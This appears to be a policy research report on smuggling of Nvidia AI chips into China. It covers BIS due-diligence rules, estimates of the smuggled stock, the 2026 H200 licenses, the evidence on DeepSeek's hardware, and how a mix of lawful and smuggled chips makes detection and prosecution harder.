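BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance explains how companies should act under this standard. It centers on red flags, which are circumstances that should make a seller suspect a violation, such as a buyer who refuses routine installation or lists a freight company as the final destination. A seller who sees no red flag may rely on what the customer says and has no general duty to verify it. A seller who sees one must inquire, and can go ahead with the sale if the answers explain the circumstance. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or present the facts to BIS. If the seller proceeds anyway, BIS may treat it as having known about a violation.

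A company cannot protect itself from liability by cutting off the flow of information, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a firm that instructs its sales staff to tell customers not to discuss where the product will end up. Such a policy usually counts as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so the firm cannot plead ignorance if a salesperson knew.

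One red flag arises when a company receives an order or service request for an item that needed a license and has reason to think that the owner did not get one, such as a presumption of denial for that item and destination. In 2025, a repairer in Taiwan who received an H200 from Shenzhen would have had to suspect smuggling, because BIS had approved no general route for that chip to China. Since the first licensed deliveries in 2026, the owner has been able to claim plausibly that the chip was licensed. The repairer must still ask, and needs to see the license or match the serial number to a licensed shipment.

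BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds red flags specific to AI chips. They include:

- a customer who received no advanced chips before October 2022, or whose purchases rose sharply after that date
- an unknown installation address
- a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling or space for the servers
- a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

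Demand for AI chips grew enormously after October 2022, so the flag about customers new since that date covers most cloud companies that have entered the business since, including honest ones. The flag can prompt a seller to ask questions, but it is weak evidence that the seller knew of a crime. A data center without the electricity to run the servers it ordered is much stronger evidence, since a real operator would not buy servers it could not switch on.

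### What a new ban does to chips already in China

A Chinese company that lawfully received an A100 in 2021 may still keep and use it, because the 2022 ban did not make the chip contraband. The ban does affect what anyone can do with the chip next. The table compares this A100 with the smuggled H200 in Shenzhen, assuming that both chips are subject to the EAR and that the people involved know the chips' history.

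| Activity | A100 delivered lawfully in 2021 | H200 smuggled in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping and using it | Lawful, unless the use becomes a prohibited one | Violates General Prohibition Ten |
| Selling it to another company in China | Needs a license, with a presumption of denial | Needs a license, and violates General Prohibition Ten without BIS's permission |
| Getting a replacement chip from abroad | Needs a license, as a new export | Needs a license, as a new export |
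| Repairing it | General Prohibition Ten does not apply | Violates General Prohibition Ten |

A lawful chip can most easily become unlawful through resale. If the owner of the A100 sells it without a license to a neighboring company, the sale is an illegal in-country transfer. The buyer then holds an unlawful chip, even though it entered China legally and may never have left the building.

A chip's legal status can change without a change of owner. In its 2025 guidance, BIS defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use, and applies this definition to chips that cloud companies already hold. A company that switches its old A100s from commercial work to training models for Chinese military intelligence therefore makes a transfer that requires a license, even if the servers stay where they are.

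Service from the manufacturer is also hard to get. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters story, reports that Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted products in China. Elsewhere, Nvidia usually replaces faulty chips under warranty, which normally lasts three years. The story does not distinguish between smuggled chips and those that arrived before the ban. For chips that arrived before the ban, the license requirement on replacements is a bigger obstacle than General Prohibition Ten. Nvidia would also have to establish each chip's history before servicing it, which may be more trouble than the repair is worth.

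### Why a later permission does not cure an earlier violation

Since January 2026, exporters have been able to apply for a license to send H200s to China, but this does not legalize an H200 smuggled to Shenzhen in 2024. General Prohibition Ten depends on whether a violation has occurred, and a later change in policy does not undo the violation. A company may therefore be allowed to run a licensed H200 but prohibited from using or storing an identical one beside it.

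BIS faced the same problem in Libya. The United States ended its comprehensive embargo on April 29, 2004, but Libya still had equipment that had been shipped there illegally during the embargo. Companies could now do business there, but it was still illegal to knowingly service that equipment. BIS addressed this "installed base" in a section of Part 764 dated March 2005.

The section divides the equipment by sensitivity. People may use or service less sensitive items without a license, but must report to BIS within 90 days what they know about how the items reached Libya. More sensitive items require a license. BIS considers applications favorably for civilian uses and generally refuses them for military or police uses. People who took part in the original illegal export cannot benefit from the section and must disclose their violation instead.

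Part 764 has no such section for AI chips in China. If lifting an entire embargo did not legalize the illegal goods in Libya, a more lenient license policy for one group of chips cannot legalize the smuggled ones in China. The Libyan example also shows that BIS could legalize future use of the smuggled chips and demand information about smuggling routes in return. The case for doing so is weaker than it was in Libya, because an amnesty would reward buyers of smuggled chips while smuggling continues, and BIS still regards advanced computing in China as a threat.

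For individual violations, BIS relies on voluntary disclosure. A company that reports its own violation can expect a lighter penalty if it does so before the government learns of the violation and opens an inquiry. BIS recommends that a company with a significant violation review its previous five years of exports, and deliberately failing to disclose such a violation counts against the company. A company that discloses can still be prosecuted, and it remains liable for what it did before even if BIS lets it keep dealing with the chips. The dealer who supplied the Johor chip would have to weigh the lighter penalty against the chance that BIS never discovers the sale.

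### Chinese law and the repair trade

Dealing in these chips inside China is generally lawful once the importer has cleared customs and paid any duty. Epoch AI and the Reuters story both report that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal there, and Reuters says the same of buying and repairing them. Chinese law does not enforce the US restrictions, so a trader in Shenzhen can offer an H200 smuggled past US export controls without breaking local law. But even an H200 with a valid US license is unlawful in China if the importer evaded customs or lacked the import approval that Beijing has more recently required.

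In July 2025, BNN Bloomberg reported that, according to two repair companies in Shenzhen, around a dozen small companies were repairing banned chips. One of the two had repaired gaming cards for 15 years before starting on AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that its owners set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 Nvidia AI chips a month and had a room for 256 servers to test them under data-center conditions. The other had switched from renting out chips to repairing them and could handle up to 200 a month.

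The repairers test software, mend fans, diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, and replace broken parts. Trade sources said a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on workload and maintenance. Some of the A100s and H100s in China had been running around the clock for years.

The two firms said they mainly repaired H100s, along with A100s and other chips. The H100s are strong evidence of smuggling because that chip had no lawful route to China at the time. The A100s are weaker evidence because some may have arrived before the ban. At full capacity the two firms would repair about 8,400 chips a year, but this figure relies on their own accounts of their success, and it includes an unknown number of illegal chips.

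Repairing restricted chips appears to make economic sense for Chinese owners, although an Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". The larger firm charged $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, roughly 5 to 9 percent of the $30,000 average chip price in the Chinese contracts C4ADS examined. An owner who can restore an H100 for that sum has little reason to discard it. Replacing it with H20s would have meant spending more than $139,000 on an eight-chip server, and H20s are less suitable for training.

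Under US law, a repairer who knows that an H100 was smuggled violates General Prohibition Ten with every repair. In practice, the United States has little leverage over a Shenzhen workshop that buys nothing from American suppliers and whose staff stay in China. BIS could fine the workshop or put it on the Entity List, but would first have to identify it. The repairers who spoke to Reuters asked for anonymity to avoid attention from US or Chinese authorities, even though their work was legal in China.

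## What China's stock of AI chips consists of

Nobody has published a full count of the AI chips in China. Analysts estimate the total by adding up what foreign companies sold there, what Chinese factories made and what smugglers probably brought in. Because the chips differ greatly in computing power, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same arithmetic speed. On this scale, an H800 or an H200 counts as 1, an A100 or an A800 as about 0.32, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.3.

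Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's AI computing power, estimated in April 2026 that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. That is roughly a third of the country's AI computing power, and about as much as the US developer xAI had at the time. Epoch gave a 90 percent probability that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its comparisons imply that lawful imports and Chinese-made chips together came to about 1.2 million. Across Epoch's range, smuggled chips would then make up about 20 to 57 percent of China's total.

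### Two ways of counting smuggled chips

A smuggled chip has to be diverted from a legitimate supply chain, and it is then usually resold in a Chinese gray market. Epoch used the evidence on diversion to make one estimate of this flow and the evidence on resale to make another, so the two should roughly agree.

To estimate how many chips were diverted to China, Epoch built a database of indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. It covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, that were allegedly diverted or that investigators could not account for. Almost nine-tenths of that computing power comes from two cases, one involving employees of the server builder Super Micro and the other involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of the allegations were still unproved in April 2026, so Epoch reduced the total. It assumed that between half and all of the $2.5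 billion of servers in the Super Micro case went to China, set the low end of the Megaspeed figure at zero, and subtracted about another 20 percent for errors in the reporting.

Epoch then had to allow for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25 percent. (A note to the same report has 10 to 60 percent, with almost the same median.) Suppose that 150,000 of the H100-equivalents in the known cases really reached China. The true total would be:

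- about 190,000 if the detection rate is 80 percent
- 600,000 if it is 25 percent
- 1.5 million if it is 10 percent.

Epoch's own calculation repeatedly drew random values for every uncertain input. It gave a median of 530,000 and a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million, so the detection rate alone can explain nearly all of the spread. There is little evidence for that rate. Epoch used tax evasion and corporate fraud as reference points, putting their detection rates at 25 percent and 33 percent. It argued that detection should be easier for chips than for many illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender also exposes the earlier shipments.

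Epoch estimated resale by multiplying the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors, 25 of which it had spoken to. A month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell banned chips, and spoke to 11. Epoch assumed 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each generally selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Seventy sellers would account for 140,000 chips if they sold 2,000 each, but only 35,000 if they sold 500 each. Epoch also raised the result by about a fifth to cover buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

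The headline figure of 660,000 is an average of the two estimates, weighted toward the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. Averaging also gives a narrower range than either estimate has, which is justified only if their errors are unrelated. But the estimates share some evidence, since several brokers appear in both sets of cases and some servers the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 may be those in the Super Micro indictment. The true range is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published one.

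Two earlier estimates are lower, one by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and one by Aqib Zakaria for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. The table shows their results as Epoch reports them, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
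|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | Not covered | Not covered |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS estimate | 216,000 (123,000 to 388,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 280,000 (110,000 to 751,000) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch's count of chips is about 25% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its figure for computing power is almost 50% higher. The difference in computing power is larger because Epoch assumed that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

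The three results support each other less than their similarity suggests, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch used CNAS's method and some of its numbers for the resale estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three results are affected.

### Lawful imports and Chinese-made chips

The H20 is the best-documented lawful part of the stock. According to Epoch, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the US ban in April 2025, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Counting each H20 as 0.15 of an H100, that is around 1.5 million chips at about $12,000 each, which fits the price in the large orders of early 2025.

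Lawful H20s therefore outnumber all the smuggled chips in Epoch's estimate by about three to one, although the smuggled chips have three times the computing power. This comparison somewhat understates the H20's usefulness, especially for a company that mainly runs models for users, because H100-equivalents leave out the chip's fast memory, which may help with that work.

If lawful imports and Chinese-made chips come to 1.2 million H100-equivalents, subtracting the H20s leaves about a million. That remainder would consist of A100s imported before the first ban, the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold until October 2023, other permitted chips and everything made in China. H800s could account for a large part of it despite their short time on sale, because an H800 does arithmetic almost seven times as fast as an H20.

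Huawei's output could account for much of the rest. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei had parts for about a million Ascend 910C processors, each with 60 percent of the H100's inference performance. That would give 600,000 H100-equivalents by early 2025 at most, since Huawei still had to turn the parts into working processors. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that recent breakthroughs had eased his worries about China's lack of advanced chipmaking. Ren had reason to sound confident in front of Xi, and the remark contains no production figures.

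The chips from Chinese companies in China's stock also include both lawful and unlawful ones under US law. Huawei obtained dies from TSMC through shell companies, and General Prohibition Ten appears to apply to anyone who knowingly buys or services a processor that contains one of them.

Chinese companies have also continued to order Nvidia products that fall below the US limits. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price above $35 billion. Nvidia may not deliver all of them.

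### What the 2026 licenses added

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license records for Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The Export Control Reform Act normally keeps such information confidential but allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives the number of chips sought as 3.4 million. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the number approved as 879,868. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have increased China's computing power by almost half.

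The committee singled out four recipients:

| Recipient | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

All four are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the department added some of them only after BIS had approved their licenses. Together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks. McGuire described the chips as "sent to China", but the records are of approvals, not shipments.

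Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. BIS had approved about one in four of the chips requested, so Rasgon did not think it was approving everything. In one application, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, roughly three times what BIS approved for Tencent and its subsidiaries. But the approval rate is an uncertain measure of strictness, because a company that expects BIS to cut its request can ask for more than it needs.

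Every application rated the risk of diversion as "low", yet several named Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee describes as possible fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had found that both firms had empty offices and links to companies under US sanctions. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called them fake companies. Nvidia replied that its limited shipments were legal and authorized by BIS. If Mast is right, some chips exported with BIS authorization were at risk of diversion from the start.

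#### How many chips arrived

On May 11, 2026, BIS's records still listed the approved chips as not shipped, but deliveries began that summer. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000.

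Nvidia's accounts provide a check that does not depend on unnamed sources. In the quarter that ended in July, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of the company's $89 billion in data-center revenue, according to 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026). In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, licensed sales to China of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, were $2.4 billion. The two quarters total at most $3.3 billion. At the average price of $30,000 that C4ADS found, that is about 110,000 chips, or an eighth of the number approved, and fewer if the H200 sold for more.

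On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). She did not say why it had stopped or how long the halt would last.

A report of a much larger stock in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with these sales. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting there for shipment to the mainland. If Nvidia had sold all of them for $3.3 billion, the price would have been $5,500 each, far too low for this chip. Either the sources overstated the number or most of the chips were still unsold. Unsold stock is the more likely explanation, because the Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was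 holding around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers.

A chip stored in Hong Kong has already needed a US export license, and it still needs Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

#### Beijing's limits on imports

China has restricted both of the Nvidia chips that the US government agreed to allow into the country. It limited imports of the H20 after July 2025, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, must approve each purchase of H200s.

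In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. China might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, less than a quarter of what BIS had approved, and officials wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. According to Tom's Hardware, Beijing also wanted the companies to keep most of their US-licensed chips off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. Chinese policy therefore seems to explain most of the gap between US approvals and deliveries in 2026, although Nvidia's unexplained halt has since added another obstacle.

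The limits have also pushed up prices. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Three people said that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes. A licensed H200 that arrives this way can breach both US and Chinese rules.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

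The mixture remains uncertain even for DeepSeek, a single, closely watched company. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Dario Amodei, who heads DeepSeek's US competitor Anthropic, thought that a substantial part of DeepSeek's chips consisted of chips that the United States had not banned but should have, chips that arrived before a ban, and some that seemed "very likely to have been smuggled". He took this as a sign that the controls were working, reasoning that DeepSeek would otherwise have had a full set of H100s.

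The mixture suggests that H100s were hard to get. It is weaker evidence that the controls held DeepSeek back, because the H800 matches the H100 at the arithmetic that AI models mostly use. Amodei took his figure of 50,000 Hopper chips from a published report, which he warned might not be true.

The chip research firm SemiAnalysis gives the same number. Its *DeepSeek Debates* says the firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, and stresses that this did not mean 50,000 H100s, as some people had claimed. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, had made that claim in a television interview. SemiAnalysis' breakdown, set out in heise online's *DeepSeek*, adds 10,000 older A100s and counts chips that DeepSeek could use through its parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer. The last two columns convert the numbers into computing power.

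| Chip | Number | Route | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | Bought before the 2022 ban | 3,200 | 12% |
| H100 | 10,000 | Gray market | 10,000 | 36% |
| H800 | 10,000 | Lawful sales in 2023 | 10,000 | 36% |
| H20 | 30,000 | Lawful sales from 2024 | 4,500 | 16% |

One chip in six came from the gray market, but those chips supplied more than a third of the computing power. Wang's 50,000 H100s would have been about twice as powerful as the 50,000 Hoppers in the table. The quantities are all round numbers and SemiAnalysis presented its total as a belief, so the breakdown is best read as an informed estimate of the proportions.

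Nvidia says DeepSeek used lawfully acquired H800s. DeepSeek disclosed that it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, cited records in January 2026 that also connect the R1 model with the H800. Moolenaar complained that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support to get more out of those chips.

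These statements are consistent with SemiAnalysis's estimate, because Nvidia and DeepSeek were describing the chips used for particular models, while SemiAnalysis was estimating all the chips DeepSeek could use. A training run on 2,048 H800s would have used a fifth of the H800s in the table. DeepSeek also said its published training costs left out earlier research and experiments, which could have run on other chips.

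#### Reports of Blackwell chips

No Blackwell data-center chip has had a lawful route to China, so later reports that DeepSeek was using them were more serious. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* describes a press report from late 2025. According to the report, DeepSeek needed the chips for its next model because they have special hardware for sparse attention, a technique that reduces the cost of running a model. Nvidia called the idea of smuggling "far-fetched" but said it pursued every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

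In February 2026 a senior US official said that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia, China. The official spoke anonymously and would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips, according to Arab News. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of the American chips before releasing the model.

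A model's weights can retain traces of the chip on which its training began. A developer starts training by filling the model with random-looking numbers, which software generates from a starting value called a seed. The pattern of these numbers depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has, and training does not erase it completely. Will DePue searched published models for such patterns and reported the results in November 2026 in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. DeepSeek's V3 matches NVIDIA's Hopper generation, and two versions of V4, released in April 2026, match Blackwell chips, which have 148 or 152 cores depending on the chip model.

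The evidence for these matches is strong. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and layout, a search in which chance alone would produce a best match of about 8 standard deviations. The six Chinese models that point to Blackwell have best matches of 49 to 1,385 standard deviations. For one of the V4 versions, DePue also reproduced the pattern on a physical Blackwell chip and ruled out AMD hardware, the only alternative explanation he had identified.

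The pattern identifies only the chip on which DeepSeek created the model's starting values. Doing that on a Blackwell and then training on another chip would be odd, so the finding is good evidence for the official's claim about the type of chip. It does not support the claim about Inner Mongolia, for which the only source is still one unnamed official. DePue estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for two to three months, and DeepSeek could have rented that many in another country, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

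The method also cannot settle the older argument about H800s and H100s, because both chips leave the same pattern, as does the H200. The newest Alibaba and Tencent models that DePue could read match the Hopper generation too, which would be consistent with H800s bought lawfully in 2023, smuggled H100s, or H200s delivered under license in 2026.

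## How a mixed stock weakens detection and proof

Until the first licensed deliveries in 2026, an H200 in a Chinese data center was close to proof of an export violation, because nobody there could have bought one lawfully. Even a plan to install restricted chips could be evidence of smuggling. In July 2025, Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in about three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, although the US government had granted no licenses for them. Today, a similar plan for H200s could be based on a licensed purchase.

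### The chance that a given chip is a smuggled one

Suppose China holds S smuggled chips of a certain model and L chips of the same model that arrived lawfully. If an investigator comes across one of them at random, the chance that it is a smuggled one is:

S / (S + L)

If there are no lawful chips, a chip chosen at random is certain to be smuggled, however few there are. With 100,000 smuggled and 400,000 lawful chips, the chance is 100,000 / 500,000, or 20 percent. The table keeps the number of smuggled chips at 100,000 and changes only the number of lawful ones. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows how many H200s smugglers have brought in.

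| Smuggled chips (S) | Lawful chips (L) | Chance that a chip is smuggled | Similar situation for the H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 100% | Before 2026 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 95% | July 2026, when few licensed chips had arrived |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% | Autumn 2026 |
| 100,000 | 400,000 | 20% | If a little under half of the approved chips arrived |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 10% | If all of them arrived |

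The smugglers do equally well in every row, but investigators have more work to do as the smuggled share falls. When 20 percent of the chips are smuggled, finding one takes five traces on average, and each trace may require records from resellers in several countries. BIS has little capacity for this. A critic quoted by CyberScoop says that the agency suffers from "chronic underresourcing" and that a single shipment of high-end chips cost more than its annual enforcement budget.

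For the H200, most of this change happened between July 2026, when very few licensed chips had arrived, and late October, when Nvidia's licensed sales were large enough to account for about 110,000 chips. An H200 in Shanghai is still stronger evidence of smuggling than one in Hong Kong, because Beijing keeps most licensed chips off the mainland. Lawful H200s don't help hide a B200, which still has no lawful route to China.

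Investigators rarely come across a chip at random, and other facts about it can make up for much of the information lost when lawful chips are mixed in. In the 20 percent example, the odds are 1 to 4 that a chip is smuggled. Suppose smuggled chips are ten times as likely as lawful ones to pass through a small local reseller. If an investigator learns that this chip did, the odds rise to 10 to 4, or a chance of about 71 percent.

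A purchase by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an shows how much the buyer's identity can add to the evidence. The university has close ties to the Chinese military and has been on the Entity List since 2001. Baptista (2026), in *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found the purchase in procurement records. Leong (2026), in *NVIDIA H200 AI Chips Slipped Past US Bans Into Chinese Military University*, reports that the university bought two H200s for its management school, at about $123,000, from a Chinese supplier, Shaanxi Bosuan Network Technology.

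The sale almost certainly broke US rules, because passing an H200 to a listed university requires a license that BIS would be very unlikely to grant. But the record does not show where the supplier got the chips. They may have come from smugglers, or from a company that imported them under license and resold some. A year earlier, only smuggling would have been plausible. The price of about $61,500 per chip doesn't identify the source either. It is twice the average C4ADS found, but Beijing's import limits have made H200s expensive on the mainland whatever their origin.

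### How lawful purchases provide cover

A smuggled chip needs the same electricity, cooling, racks, software, spare parts and engineers as a lawful one. A company that owns only smuggled chips has to explain all of these to its lenders, auditors and foreign suppliers. A company that owns 5,000 licensed H200s and 1,000 smuggled ones can point to the licensed chips to explain nearly everything, and the same staff can run both. An outsider would have to notice that the company uses about a fifth more power or spare parts than its licensed chips need.

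According to The Standard, Nvidia argues that smuggled chips make poor data centers because it refuses to service or support unauthorized products. This argument is strongest for a data center that contains only smuggled chips. In a mixed one, engineers could use what they learn from Nvidia's support for the licensed chips to fix the same faults in the smuggled ones. This is an inference from how data centers work, not a documented practice.

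Owners in China may not need permitted chips to hide banned ones, because the trade in banned chips is generally lawful there. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a hardware news outlet, found brokers who openly connect buyers with sellers.

Lawful chips are more useful as cover when a company deals with people who must follow US rules, such as Nvidia's staff or a server maker's auditors. Epoch AI cites a press report about a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. An operator with many lawful racks can easily pass such a visit.

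The best-documented example of a chip fleet that is only partly accounted for is that of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch, while Nvidia had cataloged equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. The sites clearly held a real business, and the gap appears only when someone compares the chips there with the total imported. The gap does not by itself show that the other 50,000 went to China.

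### Crediting a model to the lawful chips

When a company publishes an AI model, outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of which chips it used. Traces in the model's weights can reveal the use of Blackwell chips, but they cannot distinguish a lawful H800 from a smuggled H100 or a licensed H200, so a company that owns all three can claim to have used any of them.

CSIS points out that admitting to training on H100s would have meant confessing to something illegal under US law, so DeepSeek had a clear reason to name only the H800. This makes its statement less reliable as evidence, though it may still be true.

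DeepSeek's published figures for training V3 are plausible. They give 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on the 2,048 H800s the company named. The industry analyst Ben Thompson found better evidence of H800 use in the model's design. Many of DeepSeek's technical improvements help most when chips exchange data slowly, and slow links are the H800's main weakness. A company with plenty of H100s would have had less reason to develop those improvements. CSIS accepts this as a strong sign that DeepSeek uses many H800s, but not as proof that it uses nothing else. Some Chinese media reported that DeepSeek trained the later R1 model on H100s.

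Investigators can still compare the computing power that a model required with the lawful chips its developer owned. If the model needed more than those chips could supply, the developer must have used smuggled or rented ones. Otherwise the comparison is inconclusive, and each lawful delivery makes an inconclusive result more likely. A company can also use smuggled chips for experiments or to serve customers, which frees its lawful chips to train the model it intends to publish.

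A company that says it trained a model on lawful chips may still face legal questions. IFP argued in 2025 that the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3 had probably breached the supercomputer rule, although Nvidia had sold H800s freely. A company can therefore buy every chip lawfully and still use them unlawfully, and counting smuggled chips would not reveal the violation.

### Proving intent when the rules keep changing

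A criminal conviction requires a willful violation, so a defendant can try to argue that frequent rule changes left the law unclear. The clearest test so far is a case in Houston, where prosecutors charged two businessmen over a scheme to send H100s and H200s to China. The ring exported or tried to export chips worth at least $160 million. The two men have pleaded not guilty, and a third, Alan Hao Hsu, has pleaded guilty, according to The Wire China.

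The Justice Department announced the case in December 2025. Within hours, President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026) reports that lawyers for one defendant then argued that records of Trump's discussions with Nvidia and China might help prove their client's innocence. In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House material about the policy, after indicating that a refusal would warrant dismissing the case.

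Hoyt reversed the decision on June 15 and accepted that prosecutors had already disclosed enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The same order delayed the trial. The policy change thus slowed the prosecution and briefly put it at risk, but Hoyt ruled on the records, not on whether the later approval affects willfulness.

The defense argument is logically weak because prosecutors have to prove what the defendants believed when they shipped the chips, and an announcement months later could not have shaped that belief. The government answers that the H200 was still unlicensed during the alleged scheme in 2025. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain this to the jury.

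A jury may still wonder why smuggling the chip was so serious if the president approved its sale. Aaron Zelinsky, another former prosecutor, said the government was "sending mixed messages about the importance of these export controls." The Department of Justice added to the difficulty by describing exports of these chips to China as "strictly prohibited" in its announcement, although the law required a license and did not ban them outright. Prosecutors have a stronger argument if they focus on the missing license.

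Signs of concealment are usually better evidence of intent than the state of the rules. Prosecutors allege that the Houston group falsified shipping papers. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) adds that the group relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and that one defendant helped stage sham inspections. In a California case, the Department of Justice says investigators found phone messages about shipping chips through Malaysia to evade US export law. If the allegations are true, uncertainty about the rules would not explain this conduct, because people who believe a shipment is legal have no need to disguise it.

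So far, changing policy has not stopped prosecutors from winning cases. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counts 14 defendants in five federal prosecutions, which have produced guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence. But defendants who plead guilty never put the argument about shifting rules to a jury.

Cases about chips shipped since early 2026 could be harder to prove. A trader who sends an H200 from Hong Kong to Shenzhen can now say that the supplier claimed to have a license, a defense that would have been hard to believe in 2025. Prosecutors would need evidence that the trader knew this particular chip was unlicensed or deliberately avoided finding out. The same difficulty arises with lenders and repairers under General Prohibition Ten. It is smaller in civil cases, which do not require proof of willfulness.

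### Whether good records can restore the signal

Defenders of licensed sales reply that licensed chips come with paperwork. Greg Kehoe, a US attorney in Florida, made this point when reporters asked how the new sales differed from a smuggling case his office had just brought in Tampa. He said the key was disclosure of what the license is for and who will receive the chips, according to FOX 13's *Weeks after Tampa indictments over AI chip smuggling, Trump authorizes exports*. The Tampa defendants allegedly sent their chips through Thailand and the Philippines instead.

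In principle, records can completely solve the problem of lost signal. If BIS had a full list of the serial numbers of licensed H200s, an investigator could look up any H200 in China, and a chip missing from the list would be suspect even if there were 900,000 lawful ones.

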